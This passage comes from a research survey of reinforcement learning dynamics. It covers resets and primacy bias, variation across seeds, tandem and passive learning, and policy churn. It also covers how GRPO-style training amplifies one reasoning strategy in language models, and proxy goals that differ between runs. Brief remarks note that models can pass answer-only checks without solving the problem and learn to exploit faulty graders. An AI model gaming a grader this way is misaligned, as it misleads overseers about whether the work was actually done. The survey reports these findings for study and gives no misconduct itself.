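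Across several algorithms and sets of tasks, sample weight decay raised the interquartile mean by 13.7% to 30.1% compared with even sampling. On humanoid-run, the largest gain came at five updates per step, the highest replay ratio tested. On that task, it also beat three methods that alter the network: shrink and perturb, selective resets of units with small gradients, and a method that adds fresh weights without changing the network's current outputs. Combining it with shrink and perturb worked best, which suggests the two treat different problems. Wu and colleagues did not compare sample weight decay with resets of the whole network.

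AltNet needs a large buffer because a newly reset network has to relearn the whole task, including situations that rarely arise under the current policy. This is compatible with the value of recent data, since sampling old data less often is less drastic than deleting them.

### Designs that may not need resets

Networks may stop learning because their features, weights or value estimates grow too large, and some remedies try to prevent that growth. Hussing and colleagues fixed the length of the critic's features, which removed much of the need for resets. SimbaV2, a network design from 2025, keeps both features and weights at a fixed length throughout training.

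Such designs let researchers use extra computation for a larger network instead of more updates. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that enlarging a strongly regularized critic works better than raising the replay ratio alone.

Normalization probably doesn't make every other remedy unnecessary. Resets still improved the agents with fixed-length features at 32 updates per step. Favouring recent data also helped in Wu and colleagues' humanoid tests, which used SimBa, a predecessor of SimbaV2 that also uses normalization. Normalization can keep a network trainable, but it doesn't affect which experiences fill the buffer.

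### What a reset leaves in place

Resets help an agent that can't learn from the data it has. They don't add the experience that the old policy failed to collect, so a mouse whose replay buffer holds only trips to the crumb on the left will soon turn left again after a reset.

A complete reset briefly gives the mouse another chance to reach the wheel of cheese. If the wheel lies ten steps to the right and the new network chooses between left and right at random, the mouse will take all ten steps in a row about once in a thousand attempts, far more often than a mouse that rarely steps right. However, the fast recovery that makes resets practical also limits this chance, because a network that relearns the old data in a few thousand steps soon stops acting at random.

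The remedies that avoid the drop in performance probably give up most of this second chance. An ITER student copies its teacher's choices, so it will turn left if the teacher does. An AltNet network takes over only after training on data that the left-turning network collected. Partial resets move the weights too little at a time to make the policy random again. Preserving the old policy's behavior is useful when that policy is good, but it also keeps the agent on the worse option if it has settled there.

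Favouring recent data could even strengthen exploration lock-in. A mouse wanders most at the start, so its oldest data may include its only right turns. Once it has settled on the crumb, its recent data are nearly all left turns, and sampling them more often gives any early trip to the wheel less influence on training. Sample weight decay did well on the tasks Wu and colleagues chose, but those tasks reward steady improvement in walking and running, and don't include a worse option that keeps the agent from finding a better one.

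Resetting the network and clearing the replay buffer would remove the skewed data, but this amounts to starting training over. The agent would lose everything useful it had learned, and it might find the larger reward or settle on the smaller one again.

These experiments all measured returns or the state of the network. None tested which goal or strategy an agent adopted, or whether a reset changed it. Maheshwari and colleagues came closest in a side experiment that tested whether AltNet benefits from having different policies take turns. Four networks did no better than two, so they concluded that variety was not a main cause of AltNet's success, but they measured only return.

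A reset might or might not change the goal of a mouse that has always found its cheese in the corner. The stored mazes reward cheese-seeking and corner-seeking equally, so the new network could learn either, as the old one could. If corner-seeking is easier to learn, the new network will probably learn it again. If the old network learned it because of the order of early events, the result could differ, since the new network trains on early and late mazes mixed together from the start. Researchers could check by saving a copy of the agent just before each reset and another once its performance has recovered, then testing both in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

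## How much of the difference between training runs comes from early experience?

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach very different scores. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a task that required swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and their scores formed a separate cluster near zero. Supervised image classifiers varied much less, and the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles never exceeded 5% of the scale.

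Nobody has measured how much of the variation between training runs comes from early experience, but some experiments narrow the range of plausible answers. In the most thorough of them, the initial weights and the first random actions explained almost none of the variation.

### What a seed contains

A seed controls the randomness in the initial weights, the environment and the agent's actions. If the agent has a replay buffer, the seed also determines which stored data go into each minibatch, the small sample used for one update.

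Only the environment and the sampled actions affect experience directly, and they do so throughout training. A performance gap between two runs with different seeds could therefore come from the initial weights, the order in which the agent trained on its data, or a chance event late in the run.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents in randomly generated grid worlds, points out that a run's score also depends on the choice of test maps and on chance during the test. To address these, researchers need more maps or more test episodes, not more training seeds.

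### Varying one kind of luck at a time

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of DQN in which each source of randomness has its own seed. With every source fixed, five runs on the Atari game Breakout gave identical results. The researchers then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each:

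| What differed between runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 7% |
| GPU rounding errors | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 44% |

(To make the environment random, the researchers had the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. This makes Breakout much harder, so that row isn't directly comparable.)

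Tiny rounding errors on the GPU took tens of thousands of steps to change any of the agent's actions, but the final scores still spread by 12%. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect, in which a small difference changes the agent's behaviour, which changes its data, which makes the difference larger. This loop can therefore amplify a difference that did not come from early experience.

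The agents with different initial weights shared much of their early experience, because DQN starts by acting at random and these agents all took the same random actions. Their results still differed widely. But with only five runs per row, the true standard deviations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured ones. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the effects of initial weights and exploratory actions.

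The rows also don't add up to a total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives an example from supervised training of language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two effects were independent, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in image generators. Varying only the initial weights reproduced 67% of the full standard deviation, varying only the data order reproduced 51%, and varying only the noise used in training reproduced 77%.

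This can happen in a toy case where a run succeeds only if two coins land the same way up, one standing for the initial weights and the other for the order of the minibatches. If we fix either coin and toss the other, half of the runs succeed, just as when we toss both. Each coin therefore seems to account for all of the variation, even though neither heads nor tails on one coin makes success more likely on its own.

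### Runs that share a beginning

Researchers can test whether some beginnings are luckier than others by giving two runs the same beginning and checking whether their results are similar. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, did this with DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ, on five control tasks with unusually variable results. In the walking task, several of 40 ordinary runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those learned nothing in the next 500 either. The other runs did about as well as each other. Because the failed runs separated from the rest so early, an unlucky start was an obvious possible cause.

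For each task, the researchers drew ten starts, each consisting of a set of initial weights and a first batch of random experience. They trained two runs from each start, with all other randomness independent. If X is the start and Y and Y′ are the scores of its two runs at the same point in training, then in theory

corr(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The correlation between two runs from the same start measures the share of the variation that comes from some starts being better than others on average. If some starts usually led to failure, both runs from such a start would tend to fail, and the correlation would be high. It was around zero in every task.

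This is consistent with the Breakout results, because initial weights can greatly affect an individual run without being good or bad in general. In the coin example, two runs that share one coin also have zero correlation, even though changing that coin can turn a success into a failure.

With only ten pairs per task, the test could miss a modest correlation. More importantly, each pair shared only the first 4,000 of a million frames, so the test can't measure the effect of a chance event at frame 20,000, which is still early in training. Researchers could copy an entire agent, including its buffer, after 50,000 or 200,000 frames and continue each copy with fresh randomness. If copies made at 50,000 frames had different outcomes but copies made at 200,000 frames nearly always succeeded or failed together, something that happened between those points would have determined the outcome.

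Bjorck and colleagues also tested two other explanations and found little support for either. When they replaced more and more of a trained agent's actions with random ones, its reward fell only gradually, which suggests that the tasks weren't so delicate that only a lucky agent could solve them. Agents also didn't seem to get stuck because they hadn't learned to interpret the images. Starting with image-processing layers from a successful run only reduced the average standard deviation from 181 to 174, and increased it in the walking task.

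The cause they found was in the actor's last step, which uses the function tanh to squeeze each action into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0002 at an input of 5, so an actor that feeds very large values into tanh gets almost no gradient and can hardly learn. All the walking agents seemed to start with this problem, and most escaped it, but the failing agents never did. The failing agents were receiving some reward, and random noise added after the tanh step kept their actions varied, so this was a failure to learn rather than exploration lock-in.

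Scaling the features entering the last layer of both actor and critic to a fixed length reduced the standard deviation in the walking task from 350 to 7 and raised the average score from 769 to 962. With several further changes, the average standard deviation across 21 tasks fell by more than a factor of three. Most of the variation in this agent was therefore avoidable. Chance still determined which of the original runs escaped, but the experiments don't show which chance events mattered.

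Early luck might matter more when rewards are rare. After the first round of fixes, four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation had sparse rewards. But delaying all training until the agent had found its first reward made little difference, so training on reward-free early data was probably not the main problem. Changing how the critics were trained helped more. DrQ-v2 trains its two critics towards the lower of their estimates, so if one critic predicts zero everywhere, it can pull the other's estimates down. Training them towards the average instead cut the standard deviation on these four tasks from 248 to 143.

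Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting a network to its original weights also helped, which is separate evidence that the initial weights aren't to blame. The damage must have happened during training, but the result doesn't show how much of it came from the earliest data.

Tanaka and Mahmood applied the same kind of normalization to PPO and SAC. It narrowed the spread between runs for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC. Unstable outputs are therefore not the only reason that runs differ, and a fix that works for one algorithm may do little for another.

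### Learning from one's own mistakes

The tandem experiments in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* hold experience fixed by training a passive network on exactly the same data as the active one. The design comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

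The passive network performed worse and also learned a different policy. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average across 57 Atari games, even though they had trained on the same experience throughout.

Different initial weights can't be the whole explanation. In a version called the forked tandem, the researchers copied a trained agent, including its weights. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy began as a good player, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

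The passive copy could not act on its own mistakes. Suppose an update makes a mouse overrate a dead end. A mouse that chooses its own path will walk there, find nothing and lower its estimate. A passive mouse learns only from another mouse that avoids the dead end, so it may never correct its estimate. The experiments support this account. The passive network did better when the active one took more random actions, so that the data covered more of the alternatives. Training the passive network more on the same data made it worse.

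The loop between behaviour and data therefore corrects some errors and entrenches others. As in the hot stove effect, it mainly corrects overestimates. If early luck makes a corridor look better than it is, the error should fade, but an early underestimate can last.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, a model-based agent. Across 31 tasks, passive agents generally did worse than active ones. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route ran through places that its training data had covered a median of 650 times. The tandem agent never reached the goal, and its route ran through places that the same data had covered only 37 times.

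A passive agent's performance recovered when it collected an extra 10% of data itself. That fell to an average of 5.67% when the agent collected data only when its model's errors on its own path grew well above its errors on the stored data.

Chen and colleagues also found that even minor differences in initial weights made a tandem agent perform worse. An agent that acts for itself can correct the errors its own weights lead to. This may be one reason the initial weights predicted so little about the final scores of the agents Bjorck and colleagues studied.

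### Policy churn

An early habit can also weaken by accident. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that when DQN-type agents played Atari games, a single update changed the agent's preferred action, the one with the highest estimated value, in roughly 10% of situations. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates that much change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

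At that rate, the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times over a full training run. Most of these changes aren't improvements. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations after the agent's performance had levelled off. The likely cause is that an update based on a few dozen recorded steps also shifts the estimates for every other situation, because they share the same weights. This churn persisted with a fixed data distribution but dropped sharply when only a linear layer could learn.

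Churn makes the agent try different actions, so it acts as a form of exploration. The agents normally took a random action 1% of the time, but in many games they did just as well when these random actions stopped after the first 2% of training. Letting an older copy of the network choose the actions removed most of the churn from an agent's behaviour, and this sometimes lowered the score. Removing both churn and random actions made performance collapse in most games.

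This should make exploration lock-in less likely, but mainly when the early preference is weak. If the mouse values left at 1 and right at 0.98, a small shift in the estimates can make it go right, but the same shift won't change its choice if it values right at only 0.1. Consistent with this, an algorithm that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced churn. Schaul and colleagues note that some agents may still need random actions to get unstuck.

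It is also unclear how far these results apply to agents such as PPO, which learn action probabilities directly. Those probabilities change more smoothly than a choice of the single best action, but a preliminary test suggested that churn is also high in some actor-critic agents.

Churn also has drawbacks. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) found that unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy feed into each other and bias later updates, and that reducing these changes improves performance. An agent with less churn may learn better from the data it has, but it also loses some of the accidental exploration that could have moved it away from its early behavior.

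## Does reinforcement learning on language models amplify whichever strategy gets ahead?

Reinforcement learning trains language models on answers they wrote themselves, so an early preference for one way of solving problems can affect the data they train on later. In small controlled experiments, when strategies earn equal reward, their frequencies drift apart and the rarer ones usually disappear. When one strategy succeeds more often than another, it can overtake the other even if it starts out much rarer, though there are exceptions.

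### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and an automatic check gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The check typically covers only the final answer, so two very different derivations can earn the same reward, and a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem.

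The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the rollout's reward and std is the standard deviation. GRPO then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect. Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.

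GRPO uses the group's mean reward as a baseline. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the baseline lies between 0 and 1, so GRPO avoids reinforcing the wrong answers. But each correct answer still makes the strategy that produced it more likely, even if another strategy would have worked just as well.

Researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct:

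pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

They then average this over many problems. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never the rest, while another solves every problem 10% of the time. The first model's pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. The second has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@64 of 99.9%.

RLVR often moves models towards the first pattern. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) summarises evidence that trained models do much better than their starting models on a single attempt, but that the starting models often catch up when both get many attempts. Qu also warns that with enough attempts a model can get some answers right by accident.

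### Strategies that earn the same reward

The reward itself gives no reason to abandon a correct strategy. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that always answers correctly is equally good under the RLVR objective, whether it uses one solution or a hundred. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

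where π_ref is the starting model. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they started with. If one of them disappears during training, the cause must lie in how the algorithm pursues the objective.

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) studied this question in a toy model with 300 possible answers. Two groups of 20 answers, which they call modes, stood for two correct ways of solving a problem, and the other 260 answers were wrong. Each mode started with about 48% of the probability. They ran GRPO-style training with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per update, 50 times for each setting.

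The probabilities of the two modes diverged, generally more when the groups were smaller. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct, five from the first mode and two from the second. Each correct rollout gets the same advantage, 0.38, but the first mode is reinforced five times and the second only twice. The next group will probably contain more answers from the first mode. With infinitely many rollouts per update, the two modes would stay exactly equally likely.

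In a second test, Li and colleagues examined whether a mode can recover after becoming under-sampled, meaning that a group would contain fewer than one answer from it on average. This corresponds to a probability below 12.5% with 8 rollouts and below about 3% with 32. In 832 of 900 runs, a mode became under-sampled within 1,000 updates. It rose back above the threshold within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs, and in the typical run its probability fell towards zero.

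The first mode's head start contributed to some of these losses. In two thirds of the runs, it had 20 answers and the second mode had only 10 or 5. With 5 answers and 8 rollouts, the second mode began at about 1.5 expected samples per group, already close to the threshold. A window of 200 updates is also short, but there is little reason to expect a later recovery, because when two strategies have the same average reward, the reward never favours the one that has fallen behind. The theorem that plain policy gradient eventually finds the best arm doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that no two arms have the same average reward.

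### An urn, genetic drift or selection?

Lochab and colleagues compare this process to a Pólya urn. In the classic version, someone draws a ball from the urn at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. A colour that gets ahead early will come up more often, as a strategy does in GRPO.

However, the leading colour's expected share stays the same after each draw. If three of four balls are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is 0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75. Each new ball also changes the shares less as the urn fills up. With 1,000 balls in the urn, one more changes them by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle at a random mixture, and neither colour disappears.

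GRPO differs on both points, as another result by Lochab and colleagues implies. For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, they calculate the expected change in the log of their ratio as

η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂)

Here η is the learning rate, K is the number of rollouts and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer. The change is positive whenever the first answer is ahead, so the leading answer tends to get further ahead. Unlike in the urn, the updates do not automatically shrink as data accumulate. They do shrink when wrong answers become rare, because A⁺ then approaches zero. The urn therefore shows how luck can create a lead, but it leaves out the tendency for a lead to grow into near-total dominance.

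*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with genetic drift. In a small population, two variants of a gene can be equally good for survival, yet one eventually takes over because chance decides which individuals reproduce. Drift is faster in smaller populations, much as the modes moved further apart with fewer rollouts.

If drift were the whole story, a strategy's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. Rad and colleagues don't claim this. They use drift only for the sampling noise, which they add to a flow that already favours the leader. If y_i is strategy i's share of the correct answers, that flow is

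dy_i/dt = κ · y_i · (y_i − Σ_j y_j²)

where κ is a positive factor that sets the speed when the check is reliable. With two strategies at 60% and 40%, the sum of squares is 0.52, so the first grows and the second shrinks. At 50% each, the sum is 0.5 and neither moves, but any small imbalance will grow. Drift is therefore a good description of a near-tie, and selection in favour of the more common strategy describes what happens after that.

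Lochab and colleagues ran a toy experiment that can separate the two. It had 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs began with equal probability, one won three of five runs and the other two won one each. When their shares began at 41%, 32% and 27%, the leader won all five. Under pure drift, this would happen only about 1% of the time (0.41⁵). Five runs is a small sample, but the result fits a process in which the winner is random when the starting shares are close, and otherwise a modest head start is enough to win.

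The effect also depends on the algorithm. Rad and colleagues show that if each update also includes a penalty for moving far from the current policy, the policy follows the natural gradient flow on average. Equally rewarded strategies then keep the same ratio on average. Sampling noise would still make that ratio wander, so genetic drift would be a much closer analogy for this version.

All of these calculations give each strategy a separate score. In a language model, strategies share weights, so strengthening one may also strengthen or weaken another.

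### Keeping rare strategies alive

Lochab and colleagues' remedy gives rarer correct answers a larger share of each update. On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@1 fell by 2 points for one model and barely changed for the others. The method can only strengthen answers that appear in the current group of rollouts. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight will include it less than 1% of the time.

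Li and colleagues get around this by storing solutions in advance. Their method, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), works in three steps:

1. Before training, sample 128 answers to each problem from the starting model and keep up to three correct ones that differ as much as possible.
2. During training, check whether the current model gives a stored solution a lower probability than the starting model did.
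3. If so, train the model directly to reproduce that solution, concentrating on the tokens (pieces of text) whose probability has fallen.

The strength of the correction is max(1 − exp(−b), 0), where b is the average fall in log-probability per token. If each token has become half as likely, the strength is 0.5. The strength is zero if the solution is at least as likely as before, so TAR only trains the model to imitate solutions that have become less likely.

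TAR largely prevented forgetting. Only 0–4% of the starting model's correct solutions became at least ten times less likely, including solutions to problems the model hadn't trained on. The gains in accuracy were modest:

| Model | GRPO: pass@1 | TAR: pass@1 | GRPO: pass@8 | TAR: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.8% | 24.9% | 45.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.9% | 41.2% | 60.2% | 61.1% |

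(Unweighted averages over six mathematics benchmarks.)

Most of the improvement in pass@8 comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. There, TAR solved three more problems than GRPO with the smaller model and two more with the larger one. On the other five benchmarks, the average pass@8 barely changed. TAR clearly keeps old solutions available, but it is less certain that this helps a model solve more problems. TAR can't restore a strategy that the starting model never produced in its 128 samples.

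### When one strategy starts ahead

Strategies in real training rarely earn exactly the same reward. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when rewards differ. They trained models from scratch so that they knew all of the pretraining data, which included three sets of worked mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in computer code, each in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems and tracked which format the models used.

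The models quickly converged on one format. Within the first epoch, or pass through the training problems, a 150-million-parameter model already trained on all three formats was writing almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. By the end of training, its pass@64, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts, had fallen slightly.

The most common format did not always win. In one model, 62% of outputs were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format at the start and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM format took over within an epoch. A simple bandit calculation shows how this can happen. If each format has its own score, the average policy gradient update to that score is

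share of outputs × (the format's accuracy − average accuracy)

Suppose the 28% format is right 40% of the time, the 62% format is right 10% of the time, and the remaining outputs are always wrong. Average accuracy is 17.4%, and the update is +0.063 for the rarer format and −0.046 for the more common one. A format's share affects how fast its score changes, but its accuracy determines whether the score rises or falls. The more common format gains simply because it is more common only when the formats are equally accurate.

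The next experiment doesn't fit this calculation. Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The mix of formats at the start was about the same as before, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But this time the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant. The model ended up less accurate than the first one, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training.

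If each format had a separate score and a fixed accuracy, the more accurate format should have won again. The extra pretraining may have let the model improve faster in the OpenMathInstruct1 format once reinforcement learning began, and shared weights could also have helped that format spread. Either way, the model moved away from the format that was more accurate at the start and then produced almost no more data in it. That looks like exploration lock-in, but a direct test would be to give the model fresh TinyGSM answers and see whether it switched back. The outcome changed because of different pretraining data, not a different random seed, so it doesn't show how much chance matters.

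Model size also affected the outcome. After the same pretraining, reinforcement learning led a 150-million-parameter model to TinyGSM code and a 1-billion-parameter model to ordinary language, even though ordinary language was the larger model's least common format at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering correctly without code. With a KL penalty ten times stronger, the small model still gave some answers in ordinary language. Its pass@1 was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and its pass@64 no longer fell.

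### Choosing between strategies and building new ones

A strategy can also become more common because it suits more of the training problems. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve*, using arithmetic on 11 numbers relabelled with arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations, which suits working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which suits working backwards.

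The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to use only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or either one at random. All three versions solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on longer problems. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models trained on both strategies reached at least 95% on both types of problem, in all three runs, because they learned to match the strategy to the problem.

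When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model came to use it in about 90% of its answers. It still worked backwards on the problems that needed it, and its overall accuracy was nearly perfect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore regard the amplification of the leading strategy here as a side effect of selecting the right strategy for each problem. The conditions favoured such selection, since the two types of problem were easy to tell apart and the wrong strategy often failed.

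They saw no new strategies emerge, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did in another controlled study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a model on puzzles in which it replaces short strings of letters according to fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On harder puzzles, the model would run out of space if it applied only one rule per step.

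The trained model learned to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can turn "bae" straight into "a". These valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at about 12,500. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved none of the 32 puzzles in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it reliably solved such puzzles with 16 attempts at each. A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, also produced valid shortcuts that had been very rare at the start.

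The single-rule strategy had a very large early lead but still lost its majority. Two features of the experiment probably contributed to this. Easier puzzles made up 60% of the training problems, so the model could earn rewards before it had found any shortcuts. GRPO also compares successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. It strengthens the kinds of steps that appear in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, which filters out many invalid shortcuts. A simpler method that only imitated successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off and produced many more invalid steps.

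Qu's framework reconciles these results by considering what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more common. If it has mastered the individual skills but almost never combines them, training may teach it to do so, provided it occasionally succeeds by chance. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with small language models, some models could carry out every step reliably but failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. After a little supervised practice at combining the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains. Exploration lock-in also results from missing data, but in that case the data is missing because the policy has stopped trying an alternative.

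### Pretraining as early experience

Nguyen and colleagues explain the limits of RLVR as a form of primacy bias, which stretches the term to cover pretraining. The best test for the original bias was to train a fresh agent on data collected by the biased one. That test is not much use here, because a fresh language model would have to learn language before it could learn from a trained model's mathematics answers.

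Their experiment with handwritten digits allows a fair comparison with a fresh network, and pass@k eventually fell only in the pretrained networks. The more uneven the pretraining data, the smaller the share of weights that changed during reinforcement learning. The pretrained features also suited the rare digits less well. This fits their view that the network was relying on old features, although exploration lock-in could also have slowed its progress.

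Nguyen and colleagues compared six published language models with linear approximations built around their starting weights. The approximation was very close for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between 0.04 and 0.13. For the two trained on worked examples, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal features much less than training on worked examples did. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes place in the lazy regime, where a network fits new data with features it already has.

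This shows that the features hardly changed, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have. Any network whose weights have moved only a short distance will be close to its linear approximation, and a low learning rate, a KL penalty or a short training run could have kept these models near their starting points. The six models also differed in their training data.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by difficulty and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B on each group. Rewards rose clearly on easy problems but hardly at all on hard ones, even when a model trained only on hard problems. They attribute this to old features that are poorly suited to hard problems. A shortage of reward could have the same effect. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct answer, and the model will learn nothing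 from those groups.

Training on hard problems did preserve more variety than training on easy ones:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

(Pass@128 on three mathematics benchmarks after 512 training steps.)

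The gains over the starting model are too small to mean much, but training on easy problems or on the full set reduced pass@128 on all three benchmarks. When the researchers continued training on hard problems for 2,048 steps, overall pass@k fell because the model forgot how to solve easier problems. But pass@128 kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved. The network could evidently still learn, so forgetting explains the overall decline better than a loss of the ability to learn.

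### When agreement earns the reward

In all these experiments, an outside check decided which answers were correct. Some researchers instead have the model answer a problem several times and give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one. A strategy that gets ahead by luck then earns more reward because it is ahead.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses a simple case where each problem has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the model answers three times per update. If p is the probability of "yes", the average update to its log-odds is proportional to

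F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Training therefore raises the probability of whichever answer the model already gives more often for that problem. Accuracy can improve at first, because this helps on problems where the more likely answer is right.

With prolonged training, however, models can end up giving the same answer to every problem. Whether this happens seems to depend on how many problems they train on. Ding cites an earlier study in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

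Ding's explanation is that the problems share parameters. In the model, the log-odds of "yes" for problem i are z_i = u_i + λv, where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the common influence. Suppose that the model leans towards "yes" on half of the problems and "no" on the other half:

1. Each problem gets only its own share of the updates, so with N problems, the model becomes certain about each one at a speed proportional to 1/N.
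2. Every problem also pushes on v. At first the pushes towards "yes" and "no" cancel out.
3. Random sampling shifts v slightly, say towards "yes". The problems that favour "yes" now push harder, and those that favour "no" push less, so the shift grows.
4. The growth stops once the model gives its favoured answers a probability above about 79%, because F then falls as certainty rises.

The outcome depends on which happens first. If the model becomes certain about each problem quickly enough, the answers stay different. If not, the common shift flips the minority and every problem ends up with the same answer. More problems mean slower progress on each one, which gives the shift more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

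N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random shift, a is the model's starting confidence in log-odds, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value F can take.

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, for example, a model that starts with 62% confidence in its favoured answers would collapse with more than about 900 problems. At 73%, the threshold rises to about 8,000. Above 79%, a small common shift dies away regardless of the number of problems. Simulations with random sampling confirmed the sharp threshold and its dependence on λ and starting confidence.

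A small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, behaved similarly in some respects. Collapse was worse when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less certain. When Ding removed the shared direction from the network's output, the collapse stopped entirely, and it returned when Ding restored the direction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's yes-or-no predictions for individual runs were right no more often than always predicting collapse, partly because the network's features changed during training.

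Ding also tried a bonus for using the different answers equally often across problems. This prevented the model from giving one answer to everything, but the model then settled into another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still suffered.

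## Does the proxy goal an agent learns change from one training run to the next?

A proxy goal is harder to observe than a language model's strategy, which researchers can watch spread through the model's answers during training. Agents with different goals may behave identically until something in their surroundings changes, so researchers have to test trained agents in situations where the proxy and the intended goal conflict.

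The proxy goal an agent learns can change from one training run to the next. In one maze, agents that differed only in their random seed learned to find the same object by different features. An agent's preference in that maze had no effect on the data it received, so the result isn't evidence for a loop in which behaviour shapes the training data and the data reinforces the behaviour. Such a loop probably matters more when several behaviours earn reward. The closest evidence for that case comes from language models that learn to exploit faulty graders.

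### The proxies in CoinRun and the mazes

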